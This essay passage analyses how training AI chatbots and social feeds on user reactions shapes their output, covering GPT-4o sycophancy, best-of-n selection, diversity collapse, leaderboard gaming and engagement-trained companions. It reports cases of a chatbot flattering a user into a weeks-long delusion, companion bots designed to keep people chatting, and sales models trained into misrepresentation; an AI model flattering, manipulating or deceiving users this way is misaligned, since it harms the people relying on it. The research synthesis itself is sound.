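The improvement has limits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,000 messages from 19 people whose chats had gone badly wrong. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for about 12%. GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusions, but the sample was too small to compare the two models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 56 long conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 and found large differences between the chat interface, which most people use, and the programming interface, which researchers usually test. Published scores may therefore not reflect what users get.

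The April thumbs reward also cannot explain all of GPT-4o's weakness. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation and had human raters code the replies. GPT-4o was in the high-risk group, along with Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, which other companies make. According to 404 Media, the GPT-4o version in that study predated the sycophantic update.

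OpenAI had to act against some of its users' preferences to get this far. Some customers complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and that they had lost a friend. When Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked evaluators to compare the two models, 48% preferred GPT-4o, 43% preferred GPT-5 and the rest called it a tie. A developer who trained on those comparisons alone would push GPT-5 back towards GPT-4o.

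Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent, but it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people return to what is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. They also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use causes harm, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it is evidence against treating frequent use as a sign of benefit.

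OpenAI continued to train on user reactions with GPT-5, which launched with a router that picks which model answers a question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The risk is smaller than when the answers themselves are trained on thumbs ratings, because the users' choices affect which model answers and correctness also counts.

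### How soon a bad suggestion reveals itself

A programmer using Tab usually knows what she was about to type, so she recognizes a wrong suggestion almost at once. The only harm is the interruption to her, and her rejection records it. Her reaction is a poorer guide when a suggestion looks right but contains a subtle bug. She accepts it, Tab is rewarded, and the bug turns up a month later, perhaps for a colleague who never saw the suggestion.

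With Composer, Cursor receives the user's feedback within an hour of an edit. By then the programmer may have run the code, and a crash is evidence that doesn't depend on how well the agent explained its work. Bugs that surface later aren't reflected in this feedback either. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours without supervision, which would make feedback rarer but let users judge a finished result. Whether later judgments make better training signals in general is a separate question. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would at least be trained on the choices of people who share a codebase with the current user.

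A conversation with ChatGPT often has no equivalent of a crash to show that something went wrong. Users can press thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, when flattery is most convincing, and the harm can stay hidden for weeks. El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* recounts how Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, began by asking ChatGPT about the number pi, which his eight-year-old son was studying. For three weeks in May 2025, after the rollback, he believed that he and ChatGPT had made a discovery that threatened world security, and he contacted security agencies to warn them. Each time he had doubts, ChatGPT supplied new arguments. He saw that the story was false only when he put the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Any approval he gave ChatGPT during those weeks would have been recorded as a success.

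Most of the people who exposed the April update were better able than Brooks to recognize its flattery. The user who asked about the soggy cereal cafe, for example, already knew the answer. These users did what Cursor expects of real users, but by complaining on social media rather than through the buttons that fed the training.

The freelance designer with the angry client is in a position more like Brooks's than the programmer's. She can tell immediately whether a draft sounds right, but she will not learn for weeks whether the client pays, and she will never learn how he would have responded to the other three drafts. If the assistant asks her to rate the draft, she will probably do so before he has opened the email.

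## Can a person still steer by choosing among options already tuned to be chosen?

The designer picks one of her four drafts after training has finished, so her choice could correct what the training got wrong. How much it corrects depends on the standard she uses and on how much the drafts differ by that standard.

### Four drafts from a best-of-16 generator

Suppose that training on past choices has made the generator equivalent to picking the most appealing of 16 base-model drafts (best-of-16). Its drafts are then, on average, more appealing than 16/17, or 94%, of the base model's drafts. If the designer also picks the most appealing of four drafts, the two selections multiply, as repeated rounds of training do. Her pick is then equivalent to best-of-64 and is, on average, more appealing than 64/65, or 98.5%, of the base model's drafts.

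Her choice raises appeal by about 4 percentage points, whereas the same choice among four drafts from the base model would raise it by 30, from 50% to 80%. She has mostly repeated the selection that the raters had already made. If appeal is a poor guide to what she needs, she has also added to the error. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was the same kind of choice, because it relied on much the same reactions that training had rewarded.

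The result changes if she judges by something the raters knew nothing about, such as how well a draft protects a bigger job she hopes to get from this client next year. Assume that a draft's rank on that criterion among the base model's drafts is unrelated to its appeal. Training changed each draft's probability only according to its appeal, so the rank is still equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The probability that all four drafts rank below a given value r is r^4, so the best of them has an average rank of 4/5.

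Her pick therefore averages the 80th percentile on her own criterion, as it would have with the untuned base model. Its appeal still averages 94% because she ignored appeal when choosing.

The best of four drafts on a person's criterion averages the 80th percentile of the tuned generator's own output, whether or not that criterion is related to appeal. If the criterion is independent of appeal, the tuned output is also as good on it as the base model's. If training has pushed the drafts away from what she needs, even the 80th percentile may be poor.

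### When appeal and her goal overlap

Most real goals are partly related to appeal. To cover these cases, assume that appeal and her goal both follow normal distributions across the base model's drafts, with correlation ρ. The best of 16 drafts averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in appeal, so a tuned draft averages 1.77 × ρ on her goal. Tuning also reduces the variance of appeal from 1 to about 0.3, which narrows the spread of the drafts on her goal. The best of four draws from a normal distribution averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so picking by her goal gives approximately:

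1.77 × ρ + 1.03 × √(1 − 0.7 × ρ²)

The table shows the value of the resulting draft for her goal, with the base model's average draft at zero.

| Correlation between appeal and her goal | Random tuned draft | Most appealing of four | Best of four by her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| −0.5 | −0.88 | −1.17 | 0.05 |

Choosing by her goal among four drafts from the base model would give 1.03 in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, tuning and live choice together give more than either would alone. With a correlation of −0.5, even a careful choice only gets her a draft as good as a random one from the base model, and picking by appeal leaves her worse off than not choosing at all.

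These figures assume that the drafts differ in substance. If training removed three quarters of the variance in what matters to her, the spread would halve and her choice would add about 0.5 instead of 1.03. If the four drafts made the same offer in different words, her choice would settle only the wording. If they contained two distinct offers, her pick would average the 67th percentile instead of the 80th.

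### Why tuned generators offer less variety

RLHF narrows a model's output even when raters are almost evenly divided. If the base model writes warm and brisk replies equally often and 55% of raters prefer the warm ones, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.2. RLHF multiplies the odds of a warm reply by e^(0.2/β), so when the penalty strength β is 0.1, the share of warm replies rises to 88%. A user who prefers brisk replies, as 45% of raters do, then finds none among four drafts 60% of the time, compared with 6% before training.

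Instruction fine-tuning narrows output too, sometimes more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model OLMo 3 through each stage of training on 15 tasks, drawing 16 outputs per request. They estimated that each set contained an average of about 3.4 meaningfully different outputs for the pre-trained model and 1.8 after all the training. In the line of models trained for general instructions, instruction fine-tuning removed 38% of the original variety in meaning, and preference training (DPO) removed another 23% of the original. In the line trained to reason at length, fine-tuning on the output of just two other models removed 62%, and DPO only 4%.

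The reasoning model's short stories became much more diverse in vocabulary and phrasing during training, but the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A person comparing four such stories might think she had more choice than she did.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time. On a set of programming problems, 38% of the narrowing remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, because much of the earlier variety consisted of different mistakes. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% remained.

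Several other measurements gave similar results. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. In ten attempts at the same open-ended request, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Eight of the researchers answered a subset of the requests themselves and produced more variety than most of the models, which are now old.

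In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8; unrelated texts score 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request resemble each other. They found that answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and that 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do converge, but less than the original study suggested.

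Among 617 replies in which 15 recent models offered a single metaphor for time, 85% compared it to a river. If one model behaved like that pool, there would be a better than even chance that four independent drafts all used the river. But people have also compared time to a river for thousands of years, and nobody has a good human baseline for these figures.

The most direct evidence on menus comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Community Alignment dataset. The researchers showed 15,000 people in five countries menus of four replies to everyday requests. They had written or edited three of the replies to express different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. They then drew menus of four replies from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of these menus included a reply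 that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized economic and physical security.

Narrow menus also limit what a developer can learn from people's choices. In one experiment, an AI judge chose replies according to a set of values, and the researchers fine-tuned models on those choices. When the menus came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the target values hardly more often than before. When the menus were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in about 70–90% of comparisons.

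### When people prefer advice that harms them

The bottom row of the table applies only when a person's goal conflicts with what appeals to them, and personal advice may be such a case. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,000 Reddit posts in which the poster described a dispute and readers judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 language models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

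Cheng and colleagues then tested how such advice affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In another, 800 participants described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to justify the participant's behaviour or to condemn it.

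| Change with the sycophantic reply | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (seven-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (seven-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

Trust in the model also rose by 6–9%. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many apparently could not tell that it had been set to agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an extended version of the study in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all. Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying the advice came from an AI weakened the effect, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

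The study is limited as evidence about live choice because participants rated one kind of reply instead of choosing from a menu. In the chat experiment, the comparison model told people that their actions were unjustified, so the difference combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and a Reddit verdict can be mistaken. Still, the ratings suggest how a menu would work. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend might see one draft that defends her and one that suggests an apology. If she picks the one she considers better advice, the defence has an advantage, though every reader's preference for it may be sincere.

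### Tuning for votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows what developers do when many people's live choices become a target. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), voters compare two models without being told which ones they are, and the site combines the votes into a score for each model and publishes a ranking. Each vote is a real choice, but the developers decide which models the voters see.

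*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that predicts winning 64% of comparisons on the Elo scale. Experiments on the site confirmed that the policy gives an advantage even when the versions are identical, because the company can keep the luckiest score. In that case, people's votes help the company rank higher without helping it choose a better model.

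Meta's Llama 4 became the best-known case in April 2025. Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which took second place in a ranking based on people's votes. The version developers could download was different, and it ranked far lower once people had voted on it.

Tuning that changes the answers is harder to judge. It could make them more useful to the kind of people who vote, but tuning for votes will also pick up those voters' taste for agreeable replies. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also warns that models can overfit to the formats and topics popular with voters. A voter who wants something else can vote against such a model, but two tuned models often compete against each other, and one of them wins unless she calls it a tie.

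### Rejecting, asking again, editing and testing

The calculation for choosing among four options leaves out that a person can reject them all. Suppose the designer's criterion is unrelated to appeal and she accepts only drafts above the 80th percentile on it. All four drafts fall short 41% of the time. If she asks for a new set each time, she will look at 1.7 sets on average, and the draft she accepts will average the 91st percentile. She can also write the email herself, so the generator cannot leave her with a worse email than she could write alone, provided that she recognizes a bad draft.

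New drafts from the same generator help much less when training has worked against her goal. At a correlation of −0.5, about one tuned draft in 50 beats the base model's average for her goal by at least one standard deviation, compared with one in six drafts from the base model. If all requests were alike, the 15% figure for traditional values would mean that a person needs about 17 drafts for an even chance of seeing one such reply.

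Asking for something different produces more variety than repeating the request. *NoveltyBench* found that paraphrasing the request or telling the model to be original had little effect. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models roughly matched the variety of the human answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. The share of these sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a reply that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%, although the request didn't mention either value.

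These results complicate the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that nobody can restore lost variety through changes at the time of use alone. They tested one such change, switching off the model's written reasoning, and it did not help. Many of the alternatives evidently remain in the model, and a request can bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording requests for metaphors had a more limited effect. It made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes building in variety during training, by rewarding a generator for replies that differ from one another and meet a standard of quality.

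Training can also weaken a model's response to such requests. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained each of three language models to prefer the same side every time on questions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when the request explicitly asked for the other side. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Extra training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability.

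This training was deliberately one-sided, and commercial models learn from many signals at once, so Dierking and colleagues do not claim that deployed assistants are this rigid. But if a designer asks a heavily tuned assistant for a firm reply and keeps getting polite apologies, the assistant may have lost the ability to write firmly, in which case repeating the request will not help.

Editing lets a person go beyond what the generator can produce. The designer can add that the client approved the new date by phone, a fact that no earlier rater knew and the assistant could not infer. Picking out one fact from a thousand possibilities takes about ten bits, compared with two for picking one of four drafts. Editing only the tone may matter much less, because the offer and the argument stay as the generator wrote them.

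A person who can test drafts can judge them by a standard that does not depend on how they sound. On GSM8K, the pre-trained version of OLMo 3 solved 56% of problems in one attempt. With 16 attempts, at least one answer was correct for 94–97% of problems, so someone who could check the answers would gain about 40 points by choosing. The fully trained reasoning model solved 93% in one attempt, so checking 16 answers could add only a few points. Its training had rewarded correct answers and had already produced most of the gain that checking would have provided, which benefits the checker.

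A test restores a person's influence only if the generator has not already learned to pass it. The generator in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment had learned to pass the judges' usual tests, so those tests caught fewer of its mistakes. The designer can do better by comparing each draft with the correspondence to see whether it concedes anything the client could use against her, or by asking a colleague who knows the client to read it. Both take longer than picking a draft, and someone who already likes a draft has little reason to make the effort.

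## What do recommender systems show about learning from users' choices?

Companies trained products on their users' reactions long before chatbots were common. A social media feed such as the "For You" page on X, formerly Twitter, picks posts for each person by predicting which ones she will react to, based on what she and many others reacted to before. Feeds are therefore the longest-running case of past choices shaping what people can choose next. They are also easier to study than chatbots, because researchers can compare a ranked feed with a list of the latest posts from the accounts a person follows. That list is roughly equivalent to the base model, since it shows what she would have seen without training on users' reactions.

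### How a feed learns what to show

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred. The platform removes illegal material, gathers candidate posts for each person, ranks them and inserts advertisements. Because advertisements pay for the service, the company has a reason to keep people scrolling.

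The learning happens in the ranking step. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe the system Twitter used in April 2023. For each candidate post it predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

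score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

A feed's ranking can depend more on the weights given to predicted reactions than on the predictions themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, report that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose only these two reactions count, with a weight of 27 for replies and 1 for likes. A post that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to scores 0.235. A post with a 2% chance of each scores 0.56 and ranks higher, although the user is only a fifth as likely to like it. The predictions come from users' behaviour, but the company chooses the weights, as Cursor chose the threshold for showing a code suggestion.

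The user's reactions to this feed become training data for the next version. The score is a reward learned from engagement, and the feed applies best-of-n selection to the candidate posts. The predictor stores past choices, but the final selection still happens each time someone opens the app.

A feed can only show posts that somebody has written, whereas a generator writes new text. This difference shrinks over time because people learn to write what the ranking promotes. Milli and colleagues note that this would also change the chronological feed, so comparing it with the ranked feed may understate the effect of ranking.

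### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Platforms treat engagement as evidence of what people want, an assumption that economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how this assumption can fail even when a platform only wants its users to be happy. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when she hopes he will take the bowl away.

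In the model, a user sees one item after another. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", an item appeals to her impulsive self and she moves on to the next without deciding to. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gains v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, she also gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

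A session then has two phases. The first lasts while the reflective self is interested, for an average of 1/(1−q) items, each worth v − W to her. In the second phase only the impulsive self keeps her there, for an average of p/(1−p) items, and each of these costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

average session = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

average welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p)

If her welfare would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. In the numerical case below, W is 1.

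| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 3 |
| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart, although one leaves the user four times better off than the other. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop, sessions grow from 5 items to 10, where the content is worth nothing to the user, and then drop suddenly to zero when she quits.

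Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and welfare can favour different content for only two reasons. Either the more engaging content is harder to stop consuming, or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it has about the same value.

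Most content probably falls between chips and salad, because things that are hard to stop are often enjoyable too. Suppose q stays at 0.8 and an item's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p. Welfare peaks at 6.5 when p is about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items. Sessions are longest, at 14.5 items, when p is about 0.90, but by then welfare is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only until p reaches about 0.55.

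This rise and fall resembles over-optimization of a reward model, but more data would not fix it. The platform could predict behaviour perfectly and still go wrong, because the error comes from treating behaviour as a preference.

One assumption in the model favors platforms. The reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth, so no user loses on average by opening the app, whereas real people may also open it on impulse. The model also gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment, so someone who thinks a pleasant wasted hour has value would reject some of its conclusions.

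### What audits of Twitter and X found

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want the tweets that Twitter's ranking picks for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-work site. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, and also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

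The table gives the effects of ranking compared with the chronological list, in standard deviations (SD) of each outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the opposing side | −0.17 |
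| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

By the usual conventions, most of these effects are small to moderate. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the algorithm had learned something about what they want, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list. Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues had expected readers of the ranked feed to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test for retention, but readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions measured.

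The researchers then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty per person, that each person most wanted to see by their own account. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and hostility aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so ranking by stated preference might strengthen echo chambers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Both simulations chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already picked for engagement, so neither shows what a platform could do with all its available tweets.

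The audit captured feeds at one moment. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general, and they rated twenty tweets one by one, which is not how people read a feed. Another online audience might react differently, but each person judged both selections, which strengthens the comparison.

In a study published in August 2026, Epstein and colleagues asked more broadly whether X amplifies what its users value. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated their own values on a standard scale covering 19 of them, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You page.

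They compared the two with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Posts from followed accounts tended to match people's own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values the ranking amplified, the average was −0.15, so the ranking tended to favour posts expressing values that people said mattered less to them. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence of misalignment is firm only for Democrats. People also perceived the ranking as closer to their values than it was.

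The researchers suspect that replies explain the gap. The posts people liked or reposted agreed with their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people reply to posts they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but they would supply about two thirds of the total score if weighted 27 times as heavily as other engagement.

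Still, the engagement analysis covers 961 labelled reactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the result is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues describe a feedback loop, in which arguing with a post brings more posts to argue with, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested causally. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further and describes people as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study show the opposite pattern.

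### Are people better off without the ranking?

Experiments that take people off social media come closer to measuring welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two, by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022), in which people induced to stay off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. If heavy use revealed a large benefit, they should have become less happy. The gains are also hard to explain with the two-selves model, in which users visit only when it is worthwhile and so would not expect to benefit from staying away. But quitting a platform removes advertisements and news from friends along with the ranking, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of learning from engagement.

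Regret is another possible measure. In the two-selves model it equals p/(1−p) items per session, or three of the eight items in the "harder to stop" row. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing it, because someone who never opens the app regrets nothing. In the mixed example above, the best content still leaves the user with about 1.2 unwanted items per session. Users can't easily fix the problem themselves, either. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to bring recommendations into line with their stated preferences even when the platform gave them controls.

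During the 2020 US election, researchers tested changes to how Facebook and Instagram rank content. Guess and colleagues (2023) switched users to a reverse-chronological feed and, as Milli and colleagues report, found no significant effect on users' feelings about the opposing party between two weeks and three months later. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources, and according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), this did not measurably change people's attitudes either.

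These null results weaken the claim that engagement ranking makes people more polarized in a lasting way. Readers in the Twitter audit felt worse about their opponents immediately after reading particular tweets, and such feelings may fade. The election experiments changed only some users' feeds, so they could not detect an effect that works by changing what people post. And an unchanged attitude towards a political party is weak evidence of whether someone wanted the feed she got.

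People's deliberate choices also explain part of what they see. Studies have found that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many researchers and journalists had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

### Generators trained for engagement or sales

Some companies now train generators on the same kinds of signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over 15 versions, Meta's staff collected conversations, updated their reward models, retrained the generator and tested it. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The staff also built models that predicted users' own reactions. They found those signals noisy, but used two of them to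 pick training examples: whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and whether she would give a thumbs-up.

Seven of the eight publicly released versions raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them). Users also got something they had asked for, as violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

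Version 12 was the exception. Its replies scored higher than the previous version's under the reward model in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones, and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized, and now aim for a win rate of about 60% and never more than 65%. That limit is below the 66.7% that the best-of-n formula gives for picking the better of two drafts. Even with fresh data in every round, they optimize only a little against the learned reward each time.

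Breadth and depth would rise both for a character that stays interesting for longer and for one that is harder to leave. There is some reason to worry about the second. In its sample of harmful chats, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation in an extreme sample, but training on whether people continue would reward anything that caused such an effect. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment on farewell messages designed to keep people chatting after they meant to leave. The paper considers the possibility that angry users write more messages to complain, and those complaints would count as success if success were measured only by the number of messages.

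In advertising, the people whose behaviour trains the generator are different from the person who chooses among its proposals. Meta's Text Generation tool rewrites an advertiser's text into several versions, and she selects up to five. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the tool on old advertisements that differed only in their text, marking the version with the higher click rate as preferred. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a range of roughly 1% to 13% for that gain. Advertisers also created 18.5% more versions with the new model, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

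Here viewers' clicks shaped the proposals, but the tool served the advertiser, who made the final choice. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their training ignored which versions advertisers would select, and they used clicks because purchases are too rare to train on. A click shows that the text attracted attention, but not whether the viewer was glad to have clicked.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for harms from this kind of training. They had two open models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. They then trained the models to imitate the majority's choice, which is a single round of distilled best-of-2. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also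 learned to predict the simulated people's reasons. GPT-4o checked the results for false or harmful claims.

The table shows the second method. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of comparisons with the original.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misrepresentation or disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
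| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but the starting rates were low. Llama's flagged sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Deception and success also did not always rise together. Llama gained on social media while its disinformation fell, and Qwen misrepresented products more often while gaining almost nothing in sales.

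The set-up also explains why false claims could win over customers. The simulated customers had the pitches but not the product descriptions, much as the reward models in the reading experiment did not have the passage. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the description named no material, and a customer without the description could not tell that the claim was unsupported. Real people showed a similar preference in the one task where El and Zou tested them, choosing the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

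Developers can aim for less than maximum appeal. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as an excess of cues that are legitimate in small amounts. It steers a headline-writing LLM with one model that favours engaging wording and another that penalizes clickbait. The two-selves model supports this approach when moderate appeal goes with higher value, though someone has to decide how much is too much.

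### What carries over to assistants and writing tools

A generator lacks one of the limits on a feed. The posts X ranks come partly from accounts a person chose to follow, and those posts agreed with her values even when the ranking did not. She can also change whom she follows. A generator that writes for her has no such list to draw on and can produce whatever wording its training favoured. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that no party host can engineer a chip to make guests eat as much as possible, but a generator trained on how long people keep chatting comes closer to engineering its output that way.

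Assistants have a different safeguard, because the user asks for something specific. The designer wants a reply to her client and closes the window once she has it. She would notice if the session took more of her time. Chat characters have no such natural end point, so the evidence from feeds applies most directly to them. It applies to general assistants to the extent that people use them for company.

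The kind of harm depends on which reaction the company rewards. Feeds that learned from replies amplified anger, while chatbots that learn from thumbs-up ratings tend towards flattery. On X, reposting a post, which shows it to one's own followers, matched people's values much better than replying did. The nearest equivalent for a writing tool may be whether someone keeps a draft and sends it under her own name, which at least requires her to take responsibility for it.

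A writing tool can also learn from the reader's behaviour instead of the writer's, as the advertising tool did. The writer can then correct false claims if she knows the facts and reads the draft carefully. For example, a seller who knows that her watch case isn't silicone can delete the claim that it is. She is less able to judge the draft's appeal to readers. Suppose the designer's assistant had learned from whether clients reply to the emails it drafts. A message that restarts the quarrel would probably get a reply at least as fast as one that settles it, and the training would count both as successes.

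## Does a trained model take on the goals of those who selected it?

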